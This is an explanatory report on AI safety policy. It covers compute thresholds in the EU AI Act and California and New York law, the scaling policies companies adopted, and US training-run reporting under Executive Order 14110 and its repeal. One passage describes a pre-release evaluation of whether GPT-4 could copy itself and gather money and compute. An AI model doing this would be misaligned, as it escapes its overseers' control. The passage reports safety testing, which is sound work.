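# How AI safety ideas fare in law and company practice after their originators lose access

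## What it means for an idea to outlast its authors' access

AI safety policy consists of the laws, standards and company rules meant to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Much of it rests on a few ideas that a small group of researchers, funders and laboratory staff developed between 2021 and 2023. Legislatures, agencies and AI companies have since adopted those ideas, and in many cases the people who proposed them no longer have a say in what happens to them.

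Ideas in government have long outlasted their originators' access. An adviser persuades a ministry to inspect every chemical plant above a certain size, then takes another job, or a new minister stops asking for the adviser's advice. The adviser has lost access, meaning the ability to reach decision-makers and be heard by them, whether through a post, an advisory role, a drafting seat or a personal contact. The rule stays, and an official who never met the adviser now applies it. The official may run the inspections as the adviser intended. The official may also keep the word "inspection" but let each plant fill in a form about itself, which is dilution, the weakening of a requirement that keeps its name. Or the rule may be repurposed, so that inspectors still visit every plant but now look for unpaid taxes.

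### The originators and their access in 2023

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It began as ARC Evals, a team within the Alignment Research Center, and took its present name in December 2023. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a research institute that grew out of the University of Oxford. Policy teams at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind worked on the same problems. Much of the money came from effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Many of them had concluded that AI could threaten human survival. Their largest funder was Open Philanthropy, which Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz finance.

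Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, treat these overlapping groups as one community with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. They studied four areas in which it forms and reproduces itself: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. A student might join a reading group, get career advice from the same circle, take a job at an AI company and read the forums' research in the evenings. The community also survived the loss of a major patron, the Future Fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which gave it a large amount of money in 2022 and dissolved within the year, when FTX went bankrupt. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the spread of members through industry, universities and policy organisations "ensures their continued input into global discourse about AI". Such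 input is less than access to decisions, which took a more specific form in Washington.

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) lists where they worked. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's three chief lieutenants on AI legislation, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come directly from OpenAI. Others worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, and for the House Science and Senate Commerce committees. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows nonprofits to pay for such staff.

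Many of Politico's sources called the arrangement a conflict of interest. Effective altruists disliked the report's tone, and the forum thread *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA* opens with a complaint about its hints of "shadowy tendrils". One commenter there still thought the funders' strategy of working inside companies deserved discussion, and pointed to an argument that institutions avoided funding public campaigns to pause AI because such campaigns might reduce their influence. The reporting establishes that the fellows had access, but it gives much less evidence of what any of them changed.

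The placements were also temporary. The Horizon Institute for Public Service trained the fellows and helped them find posts. It started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I* gives the length of a placement as one or two years. If a bill that a fellow helped draft in 2023 passed, it would probably take effect after that fellow had left.

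In mid-2023 a contributor to an effective-altruist forum forecast that the community's influence might be at its peak and could soon decline. A year earlier, anyone who wanted to reduce the risk of an AI takeover had to go to this community for answers. Now governments were planning a summit, and the contributor expected officials to turn instead to eminent scientists such as Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had put their reputations behind warnings of the danger. The contributor urged colleagues to befriend the newcomers quickly, even if their own research suffered somewhat, because an institute's agenda is easier to shape when the institute is new.

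Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, had predicted something similar for a wider group, including campaigners against autonomous weapons and protesting Google employees. Belfield expected the issue's novelty to wear off, the terms of debate to harden and the subject to become more political: "The window of influence may be shrinking, but it is unlikely to close". The two forecasts differ on the cause, which matters for the rules left behind. Experts displaced by more famous scientists leave their ideas to people who share their worry, but experts who lose a political fight may leave theirs to people who do not.

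By May 2024, the AI safety community's ideas had spread further than its power to act on them. In *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, Frazier (2024) found that officials in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union were voicing concerns that had originated in the community, while the AI laboratories' long-term plans had hardly changed.

### Four ideas and the term "frontier model"

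A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For a typical language model, a common estimate is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above a threshold of 10^25 and just below one of 10^26. A developer can calculate this before training starts, so officials can know whom a duty covers before there is a model to test. But compute is only a proxy for what the model can do, which is what officials care about.

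A dangerous-capability evaluation directly tests whether a model could do, or substantially help with, something catastrophic, such as making a biological weapon. Testers give the model tasks, often with tools such as a web browser, and compare its performance with a level considered dangerous or with what people manage unaided. ARC Evals ran an early evaluation on OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, to see whether the model could copy itself to new computers and gather money and computing power. The model failed, but failure is weaker evidence than success, because a model that fails under one set of instructions may succeed under better ones.

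A responsible scaling policy, or RSP, is a company policy that ties stronger safeguards to levels of capability written down in advance. For example, if a model can give real help to a novice who wants to make a pathogen, the company must protect the model's weights (the file of trained parameters) against theft and block such requests before release. Evaluations show which level a model has reached, so the policy depends on the quality of those tests. The original form of an RSP also included a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or release if the safeguards were not ready. ARC Evals developed the approach, and Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. Other companies use different names for these policies, and the general term is safety framework.

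Compute reporting requires developers to tell a government about large training runs. A developer above the threshold might have to disclose that a run is planned or under way, who holds the weights, how the company guards them and what its tests found. The requirement forbids nothing, which makes it far milder than the licences that some of the same people proposed in 2023. Its purpose is to warn the government before a dangerous model launches, so that officials have time to prepare.

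People in the field had long spoken loosely of models "at the frontier". "Frontier model" became a policy term in July 2023 with *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper by Markus Anderljung of GovAI and co-authors who included staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *Frontier AI Regulation* defined frontier models by their potential for harm, as highly capable general-purpose models whose abilities could be enough to threaten public safety severely. Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which defined them by relative capability, as models more capable than the most advanced then in existence. Lawmakers later kept the term but wrote their own definitions, often with a compute threshold.

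### Two accounts of how ideas travel

Political scientists have studied for decades how ideas pass from experts into policy. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on international policy coordination, describes "epistemic communities", which are networks of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Members share values, beliefs about what causes what, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project. They gain influence when leaders are uncertain. After a shock, leaders may not know which policies would work or even where their own interests lie, so they ask the experts, who explain the causes and rule out some options. Some of the experts then take posts in agencies and secretariats, and their influence becomes institutional. Haas's main examples include the scientists who pressed for limits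 on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 was a similar shock for officials who had never thought about AI.

The AI safety community fits Haas's definition of an epistemic community imperfectly. Haas distinguishes epistemic communities from interest groups and social movements by their shared causal beliefs and consensus knowledge base. Members of an interest group or a social movement share interests, but their knowledge base is disputed or absent. Critics can argue that the AI safety community lacks a consensus knowledge base. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built an intellectual ecosystem outside academia and perhaps gave up some of academia's strengths. An adviser whose authority other experts contest is easier to dismiss when the government changes.

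Haas writes in the essay that ideas "would be sterile without carriers", because people must bring them into institutions and decide which new ones to admit. But Haas also writes that organisations rarely reopen old choices unless a crisis forces them to. In the 1970s, for example, the Norwegian oil ministry applied to offshore rigs the safety regulations it had earlier applied to tankers. In *Epistemic communities, world order, and the creation of a reflective research program*, Adler and Haas (1992) hold that experts' influence persists mainly through the institutions they helped to create. Together these passages suggest that a rule will survive its authors but stop developing until something goes wrong, when whoever then has influence with officials will rewrite it.

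Nuclear arms control is a useful precedent. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, traces how governments selected, retained and spread an idea from an American community of strategists and scientists, which was actually several factions with common rivals. Belfield credits that community with a key role in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. General evidence of this sort is scarce. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, observes that the concept of epistemic communities had hardly evolved since 1992 and that most studies focused narrowly on groups of scientists.

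The second account puts less weight on experts. Finnemore and Sikkink's 1998 article *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* divides the life of a norm (a shared standard of proper behaviour) into three stages, each with its own motives. First, committed promoters try to persuade others that the standard is right. If they win over a critical mass of influential states or organisations, a "cascade" begins, in which others quickly adopt the norm. CIRIS's *Norm Cascade in International Relations* summarises their reasons as ranging from moral conviction to reputation and international pressure. In the last stage, internalisation, people comply out of habit and no longer argue about the norm.

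On Finnemore and Sikkink's account, the fate of a norm whose promoter loses access depends mainly on timing. If the loss comes before the tipping point, the norm probably dies. After that point, the norm can spread without the promoter's help, because later adopters have their own motives. Those motives also create a risk, because a company that publishes a safety framework to match its competitors gets most of the reputational benefit from publishing it and rather little from the demanding clauses inside. Haas's account therefore leads us to expect rules that survive but become outdated, while Finnemore and Sikkink's suggests that rules will spread and, quite possibly, lose substance as they do.

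### Four questions to ask of a rule

A rule may last only because it takes no effort to obey, so we can't tell from its survival alone which of these has happened. Haas recommends comparing policy before, during and after the experts' period of activity. Four questions are useful for studying the years after, and each is easiest to understand through an invented case.

One test of whether a rule binds a company is whether the company follows it when doing so is against its interests. Suppose a company has promised not to release any model above a certain capability until it has secured the weights against theft. For two years no model comes close, and the company reports perfect compliance. Then a model exceeds the threshold, the security work needs five more months, and a rival launches next week. An outsider can learn much about the promise only from what the company does that week. The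 rule binds if the board waits, but if it redefines "secured" to allow the release, the two years of compliance were very weak evidence that the rule would bind.

Whether an idea outlasts its authors' access depends partly on whether others can update it. Imagine a statute that applies to models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, a threshold its drafters chose because models of that size worried them. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability each year. After three years, a developer can build an equally worrying model with 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, an eighth of the threshold, and the statute won't apply. An agency can fix this quickly if it has the power to change the number and a written record of why the drafters chose it. If only the legislature can change the number, and the one person who understood the reasoning now works elsewhere, it will probably stay the same.

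Whether an idea outlasts its authors' access also depends on whether anyone else enforces it. Suppose a law requires developers to report large training runs to an office with two employees and no technical staff. While the law's author is in government, the author reads each report and calls the companies about the gaps. After the author leaves, the reports still arrive, but the office only files them. The legal duty hasn't changed, but one company sends its report eight months late and hears nothing, because only the author had been enforcing it.

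The last question is whether the rule still targets the original harm. Suppose a government builds a testing centre to find out whether new models could help terrorists make a pathogen, and gives it a budget, good engineers and the legal power to delay a release. A later minister keeps all of this but tells the centre to test whether models give unflattering answers about the government instead. Companies obey at real expense, the staff revise the tests every month, and the minister fines anyone who refuses. The rule does very well on the first three questions, even though nobody is testing whether models could help make a pathogen.

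## Compute thresholds that decide which models are regulated

Most AI models pose no serious danger, so a legislature that wants to regulate the few that might needs a way to identify them. The European Union, California and New York all use a threshold of training compute, as the US federal government did for just under fifteen months. The heaviest duties in these laws fall only on developers with a model above the threshold. If the threshold becomes outdated, so does every duty that depends on it, even if the wording of those duties hasn't changed.

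### Why lawmakers chose compute

A company can tell before training that a model will cross a compute threshold, because it has to set aside the computing power well in advance. The EU's legislators gave this reason in the recitals (the explanatory opening) of the AI Act, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains. Officials could have used test scores or user numbers instead, but test scores require a finished model and users arrive only after release.

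Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, explains why compute is also easier to police than data or algorithms. Large training runs need buildings that draw a great deal of power, governments can restrict sales of the most advanced chips, and the operations used in training can be counted. More compute also lets a developer train a larger model on more text, and such models have generally done better on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

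The 6 in the estimate 6 × N × D (N parameters, D training tokens) is the number of operations per parameter for each token. The model performs about two to process the token, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, an openly released model of July 2024, with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens:

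6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Training Llama 3.1 405B took nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, but less than two-fifths of the American threshold of 10^26. EU law therefore treats the model as a likely source of systemic risk, while the 2023 American executive order would not have required Meta to report it.

The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for general-purpose models include an annex on counting compute. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reproduces some of the worked examples. In one, the Commission calculates that a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens used 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which matches the formula. Another example estimates compute from hardware use. A developer runs Nvidia H100 chips for a total of 370,000 hours, or 1.3 × 10^9 seconds. At each chip's peak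 speed of about 10^15 operations per second, the total would be 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission's figure is 6.5 × 10^23, about half of that, because chips rarely run at full speed in practice.

The hardware example also shows that people misread FLOP because a chip's speed is a rate, measured in operations per second, while a threshold for models is a total. Article 51 of the AI Act refers to the "cumulative amount of computation" used for training. President Biden's order used both, with a total of 10^26 operations for models and a rate of 10^20 operations per second for computing clusters.

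### Where 10^26 and 10^25 came from

Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) traces compute-based regulation to two groups of researchers in 2023, one led by Markus Anderljung of GovAI and the other by Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind. An appendix to the white paper by Anderljung's group, *Frontier AI Regulation*, gave 10^26 FLOP as an example of a threshold above which a model might have dangerous abilities.

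Three months later, in October 2023, Biden's executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The order does not explain the 10^26 figure or cite a source for it, so the match with the white paper suggests, but does not prove, that the figure came from there. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, the leading model of the time. The order's threshold was almost five times higher, so it covered no model then on the market and would begin to matter only with the next generation.

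EU negotiators settled on 10^25 that December, in the last days of bargaining over the AI Act. The Commission said at the time that this threshold covered GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. In *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the Commission wrote that the threshold was meant to single out the most advanced models and that it expected to adjust the number as the technology advanced. The American threshold was ten times higher because it was meant to give warning of models that did not yet exist, while the EU wanted to regulate models already on sale.

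The European threshold also allows exceptions in both directions. Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has "high impact capabilities", but its developer may argue that it exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on grounds such as its number of users or its access to tools.

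American state legislators copied the federal compute threshold and added financial criteria. Senator Scott Wiener's California bill SB 1047, which had the Center for AI Safety Action Fund among its sponsors, covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of more than $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because small specialised models might be just as dangerous as large ones. He then asked a group of academics for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and urged lawmakers to provide for changing both the numbers and the metrics. Anderljung reviewed a draft of the report, so at least one of the idea's originators still had some access in California.

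In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold as the bill he had vetoed. Its full set of duties applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's legislature had passed a bill in June 2025 with a 10^26 threshold and a $100 million cost test, and the state later moved towards California's revenue test. In June 2026, seventeen months after Biden's order was revoked, a draft bill in the US House of Representatives used the order's 10^26 threshold.

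The money tests protect start-ups and university laboratories, but a cost test exempts larger models over time as computing gets cheaper. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 percent more performance each year since 2023. If a run of 10^26 FLOP costs $300 million today, at that pace it would cost about $91 million in three years, and a new model trained with the same compute would fall outside a law with SB 1047's cost test. A revenue test avoids this problem but could exempt a small company that trains a dangerous model.

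### Whether a fixed number keeps working

Belfield argues that compute-based regulation places a light burden on industry, because only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and each does so once or twice a year. This is true of runs at the frontier, but as the frontier advances, more and more developers pass a fixed threshold. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* records an average of roughly two new models a month above 10^25 FLOP during 2024.

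A 2025 forecast projected that 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90 percent range of 103 to 306, and that 81 would exceed 10^26, with a range of 45 to 148. It extended recent growth in training compute and assumed that developers would continue to divide compute between large and small runs much as before. It also projected that a moving threshold, covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest run so far, would capture only about 14 to 16 new models a year, and that this number would hardly grow.

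Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reached similar numbers with a different method. It projected spending on the largest training run, the performance that money would buy and the length of the run, then allocated compute to other models according to the historical pattern. Its median forecast was about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with about 10 in the conservative scenario and 80 in the aggressive one, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Steady growth between those medians would give more than 100 at the end of 2028, which is higher than 81 but well inside the other forecast's range. Both forecasts extrapolated from much the same history, so their agreement only modestly supports them.

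The forecasts for 10^25 are easier to check against actual counts than those for 10^26. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 has 33 entries, the newest from mid-2025, and its researchers could not rule out 22 more. To reach 165 by the end of 2028, developers would need to add 132 models in three and a half years, or just over three a month. At the 2024 rate of two a month, the total would be 117, which is in the lower part of the forecast range. Only two models on the list have estimates above 10^26, too few to check a forecast of 81. They are xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. Growth in compute has so far been close to what the forecasts assumed. Epoch AI's projection had the largest runs growing 4.6-fold a year, and its dashboard of November 2026 gives a long-run rate of 5.

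Growth at that pace uses up a safety margin quickly. If frontier compute doubles every six months, a tenfold increase takes log2(10) ≈ 3.3 doublings, or about 20 months. With Epoch AI's current doubling time of 5.2 months, it takes a little over 17. Grok-3 fits the trend rather well. It came out 23 months after GPT-4 and used about 22 times as much compute, or one doubling every 5.2 months. The American threshold was almost five times GPT-4's compute when Biden signed the order, but by February 2025 the largest known model had used more than four times the threshold.

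The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP still covers the most advanced models, but it no longer separates them from less advanced ones. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, was trained with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 50 times the threshold.

Whether this calls for a higher threshold depends on the threshold's purpose. If it is meant to give a small office a short list of the world's leading models, it has to rise as those models use more compute. If it is meant to cover every model that could, for example, help a novice make a pathogen, it may have to fall, because better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute each year. A threshold of 10^25 can therefore be too low for the first purpose and, later, too high for the second. Whoever updates it has to decide which purpose its originators had in mind, or choose a new one.

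### Undisclosed compute, and compute spent after training

The leading companies rarely publish the figures needed for the 6 × N × D formula. Epoch AI labels only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision, and none of those nine is for a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. For eight others, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Epoch AI gives no number and infers that the model probably crossed the threshold from its performance and the company's resources.

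When a company discloses too little about a model's training compute, Epoch AI's researchers often estimate it from test scores. For each test, they fit a curve of score against compute using models whose compute they know, then read off the compute that would explain the other model's score. To check the method, they hid the true figure for one known model at a time and tried to recover it. Their estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24 and the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25, so an official using this method would have wrongly placed the model above the European threshold.

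Regulators therefore depend on developers to report their own compute. In the EU, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks when a model crosses the threshold or the company expects it to. The company also supplies its compute estimate and the method behind it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Ansari's hardware study found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lacked an independent technical means of checking such figures. Cloud companies' billing records could help now, but each provider sees only its own customers, and some developers own their data centres. Meters built into the chips would provide better evidence. Ansari cites an estimate that the chip industry would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and then four more years to deploy enough of them.

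The dependence on company figures matters most for models near the threshold, a sizeable group given Epoch AI's 22 uncertain models. A developer far above the threshold has little reason to lie, since nobody would believe that a leading model used less compute than GPT-4.

Even an honest figure leaves out inference, the computation a model performs each time someone uses it. California's law counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the further training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant, but not inference. A company can use inference to make a model more capable by letting it reason at length, or by having it try a problem many times and choosing the best answer. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) suggests that an ability which would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might take only 10^24 in one that works longer on each question. The second model's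 training compute would be a tenth of the European threshold. These numbers are illustrative, but Pistillo and Villalobos, whose work Ansari summarises, list heavy use of inference as one of four ways to stay under a threshold. The others are fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of existing models and expanding a model that someone has already trained.

OpenAI's releases show that model size and ability are now only loosely linked. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of initial training to continue the growth of earlier versions, but OpenAI reversed the trend. Its previous model, GPT-4.5, had disappointed despite its size, and Epoch AI analyst Josh You believes OpenAI considered it worse at programming than a smaller Anthropic model. Developers might also escape duties through gaps in the statutes, for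 example over derivatives of regulated models.

### Hooker's critique and the defence by Heim and Koessler

Sara Hooker, then head of the research laboratory Cohere For AI, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in a 2024 paper, *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so lawmakers who set a fixed threshold overestimate how well anyone can predict what a model of a given size can do. One of the paper's examples is Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model that outperforms the far larger Falcon 180B from 2023. Llama 3 8B took about a fifth as much compute to train (about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, compared with about 4 × 10^24 for Falcon 180B, by the 6 × N × D formula). Hooker preferred a threshold that changes as the field does and an index that combines compute with other signs of risk.

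In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler, who both worked at GovAI, accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk and defend using it only as a first filter. They argue that a developer whose model crosses the threshold should notify the government and test the model, and that the test results should then determine which safeguards the developer needs. On this view a false alarm does little harm, because the developer of a harmless model faces only some paperwork and a round of tests. They also compare alternatives, including risk estimates, capability tests and "effective compute", which adjusts the raw total for better training methods. They conclude that raw training compute is the most suitable starting point because officials can measure it early and cheaply, and outsiders can in principle verify it.

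Both sides reject compute as the sole measure of danger and want the threshold to change, but they differ over the models it misses. A dangerous model can fall just below the threshold, and if nobody outside the company has a duty to test it, Heim and Koessler's second stage never begins. Cheaper training and heavier use of inference have made such a miss more likely since 2024, which strengthens Hooker's case. But lawmakers still have no better way to identify a model before it exists, and tests for dangerous abilities could replace the threshold only if someone were willing to test every model. The case for compute as a first filter still seems sound, provided somebody keeps the threshold current.

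### Who may change the number

Biden's order let the Secretary of Commerce define and update the technical conditions for reporting. The Commerce Department proposed a detailed rule in September 2024 that kept the 10^26 threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before anyone had changed the threshold.

California's SB 53 makes the compute threshold harder to update than SB 1047 would have. Under SB 1047, a state agency would have set the threshold itself from 2027. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions each year, with the first recommendations due by January 1, 2027, and the legislature must pass any change. New York's legislators also wrote a threshold of 10^26 operations into their statute.

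The European Commission has the strongest power to change its threshold and has not used it. Article 51 of the EU AI Act obliges the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, and lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons. The Commission can do this through a delegated act, a secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. But the article sets no deadline or formula, so the Commission decides when an update is necessary.

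The European Commission has been considering a change to the threshold since at least mid-2025. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would brief member states on its plans that September. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to a change, although experts and governments had urged one and tens more models were about to cross the threshold. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, but *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments, lists eleven changes, none to Article 51, which sets the threshold.

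People want the threshold updated for different reasons. Yoshua Bengio and other experts support revising it and letting companies rebut the presumption of risk. France and Germany want a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Epoch AI's list includes only two models from an EU company, both from the French developer Mistral, at an estimated 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and co-authors, whose proposal Ansari's hardware study describes, recommend 10^26 with periodic reviews. That would put both Mistral models below the threshold, along with GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and every other model on the list with a numerical estimate except Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4. The Commission could still designate dangerous models below the new threshold individually. If it did so readily, the change would let its staff concentrate on the models that matter most, but otherwise it would weaken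 the regulation.

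## Reporting large training runs to the US government, and the repeal of that duty

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023 required companies to tell the Department of Commerce if they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper by Anderljung's group, had recommended registration and reporting a few months earlier so that regulators could see what developers were building. The duty ended on January 20, 2025, when President Trump revoked the order.

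### What companies had to report

The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start collecting information from developers. They had to describe their current and planned training runs and how they protected those runs from attack. They also had to disclose who held the model's weights and what protected the weights from theft. They had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and any safety measures they had taken.

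Until the government wrote guidance on red-team testing, companies had to include in their reports the results of any tests they had run on whether a model could make biological weapons easier to obtain, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself. The requirement covered only tests a company had run, so a developer that had never tested for biological risks had no such results to report.

Owners of large computing clusters had a separate duty to report each cluster's location and total computing power, even if they trained no models themselves. The duty covered any cluster in a single data centre with network links above 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second, which is the speed of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A cluster at the threshold would need 10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days, to complete a reportable training run at its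 peak speed, and a little over three weeks at half that speed. Officials could therefore use the reports to see who was able to carry out such a run, including companies that had not announced one.

### Why a defence production law was the legal basis

Congress had passed no law on frontier models, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which helps presidents ensure that industry can supply the military. One section lets the president demand information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of what American industry can produce. Earlier orders had delegated this power to Commerce and, within it, to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which also administers export controls.

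The Bureau then had to explain, in a proposed rule of September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024), why a safety report counted as a matter of defence supply. It argued that makers of aircraft, radar and cybersecurity software already used AI and that larger models could improve their products. Officials therefore needed to know how many companies were developing such models, whether the models were reliable enough for military use and whether an enemy could disable them. Only the Bureau's last argument, that adversaries or terrorists could use a model to develop weapons, was close to what Anderljung's group had worried about. The Bureau also wrote that the reports would help officials decide whether to "stimulate development" of the models. A later administration could have used the same reports to speed up AI development without changing their legal basis.

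Critics thought the Act was a poor fit for the reporting duty. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, criticised Biden for basing the duty on a Cold War law. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *The AI Executive Order*, raised questions about the Act's scope and about constitutional limits on forcing companies to disclose information. The section the Bureau relied on gave officials no power to stop a training run, whatever a company reported.

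### The two rules Commerce proposed

An executive order can direct an agency to collect information, but a regulation sets out who must file, when and in what form. Under the September 2024 proposal, companies would have notified the Bureau every quarter of any training run above 10^26 operations that they were conducting or planned for the next six months. For example, a notification due on April 15 would have covered plans up to October 15. The Bureau would then have sent questions on training, weights and test results, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. A company with nothing further to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop filing.

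The proposal also raised the network speed in the cluster definition to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that all the machines be in one data centre. The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one employee's time. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to the use of compute thresholds (Omaar, 2024, *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*).

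The second proposal, of January 2024, would have required cloud providers, which rent out computing power, to verify the identity of foreign customers and tell Commerce when one of them trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. This rule had a different legal basis, the president's emergency economic powers. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 118-75*, Biden notified Congress that foreign cyberattacks remained an "unusual and extraordinary threat". The law firm Arnold & Porter (2024) explains that on January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first administration, Trump ordered Commerce to require the identity checks, and that Biden's order added the reports on AI training.

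The cloud rule drew much louder opposition. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade association for internet infrastructure companies, alleged "fatal flaws" and said that the rule's definition of a cloud service could cover almost any website where users type something in. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) argued that the administration had published no clear evidence that the rule was needed, and that foreign customers might begin to distrust American providers. ITIF is the parent organisation of the Center for Data Innovation, so its objection and Omaar's are not fully independent.

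The Commerce Department seems to have finalized neither rule. Comments on the reporting rule closed on October 11, 2024, 101 days before the change of president. That November, the AI policy database AGORA still listed the rule as a proposal (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*). In March 2025, two months after the repeal, AGORA also listed the cloud rule as a proposal (*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*).

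### What companies filed before the repeal

Companies did file some information, in response to a mandatory survey. The Bureau sent it on January 26, 2024, two days before the order's deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning models that the order covered. According to *AI Tech Giants Will Have to Report Training and Safety Tests*, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said companies would have to report "every time they train a new large language model" and share their safety data. The survey was narrower than that, and the quarterly reports that would have updated it depended on the unfinished rule.

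Almost nothing about the companies' answers is public. The Defense Production Act treats them as confidential business information. In its Federal Register notice, the Bureau confirmed that it had collected information but did not list the companies or describe what it had learned. The Bureau also wrote that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", so the most useful answers in 2024 would have been about companies' plans. The first model known to have exceeded 10^26 FLOP, xAI's Grok-3, came out about a month after the repeal. xAI probably trained much of it while the order was in force, but there is no public record of whether the company told the Bureau.

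Ansari credits the order with showing that governments can administer compute-based reporting and that reporting by cloud providers is feasible. One confidential survey is thin evidence for the first claim. The second has even less support, because the cloud duty never got beyond a proposal. Engineering studies that Ansari reviews are more encouraging. In one, software identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested such software against customers who disguise their work. A customer could also split a run among several providers. Officials could not have used the proposed American rule to check what American developers reported about themselves, because it covered only foreign customers.

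### Reporting to the European Commission and California's emergency office

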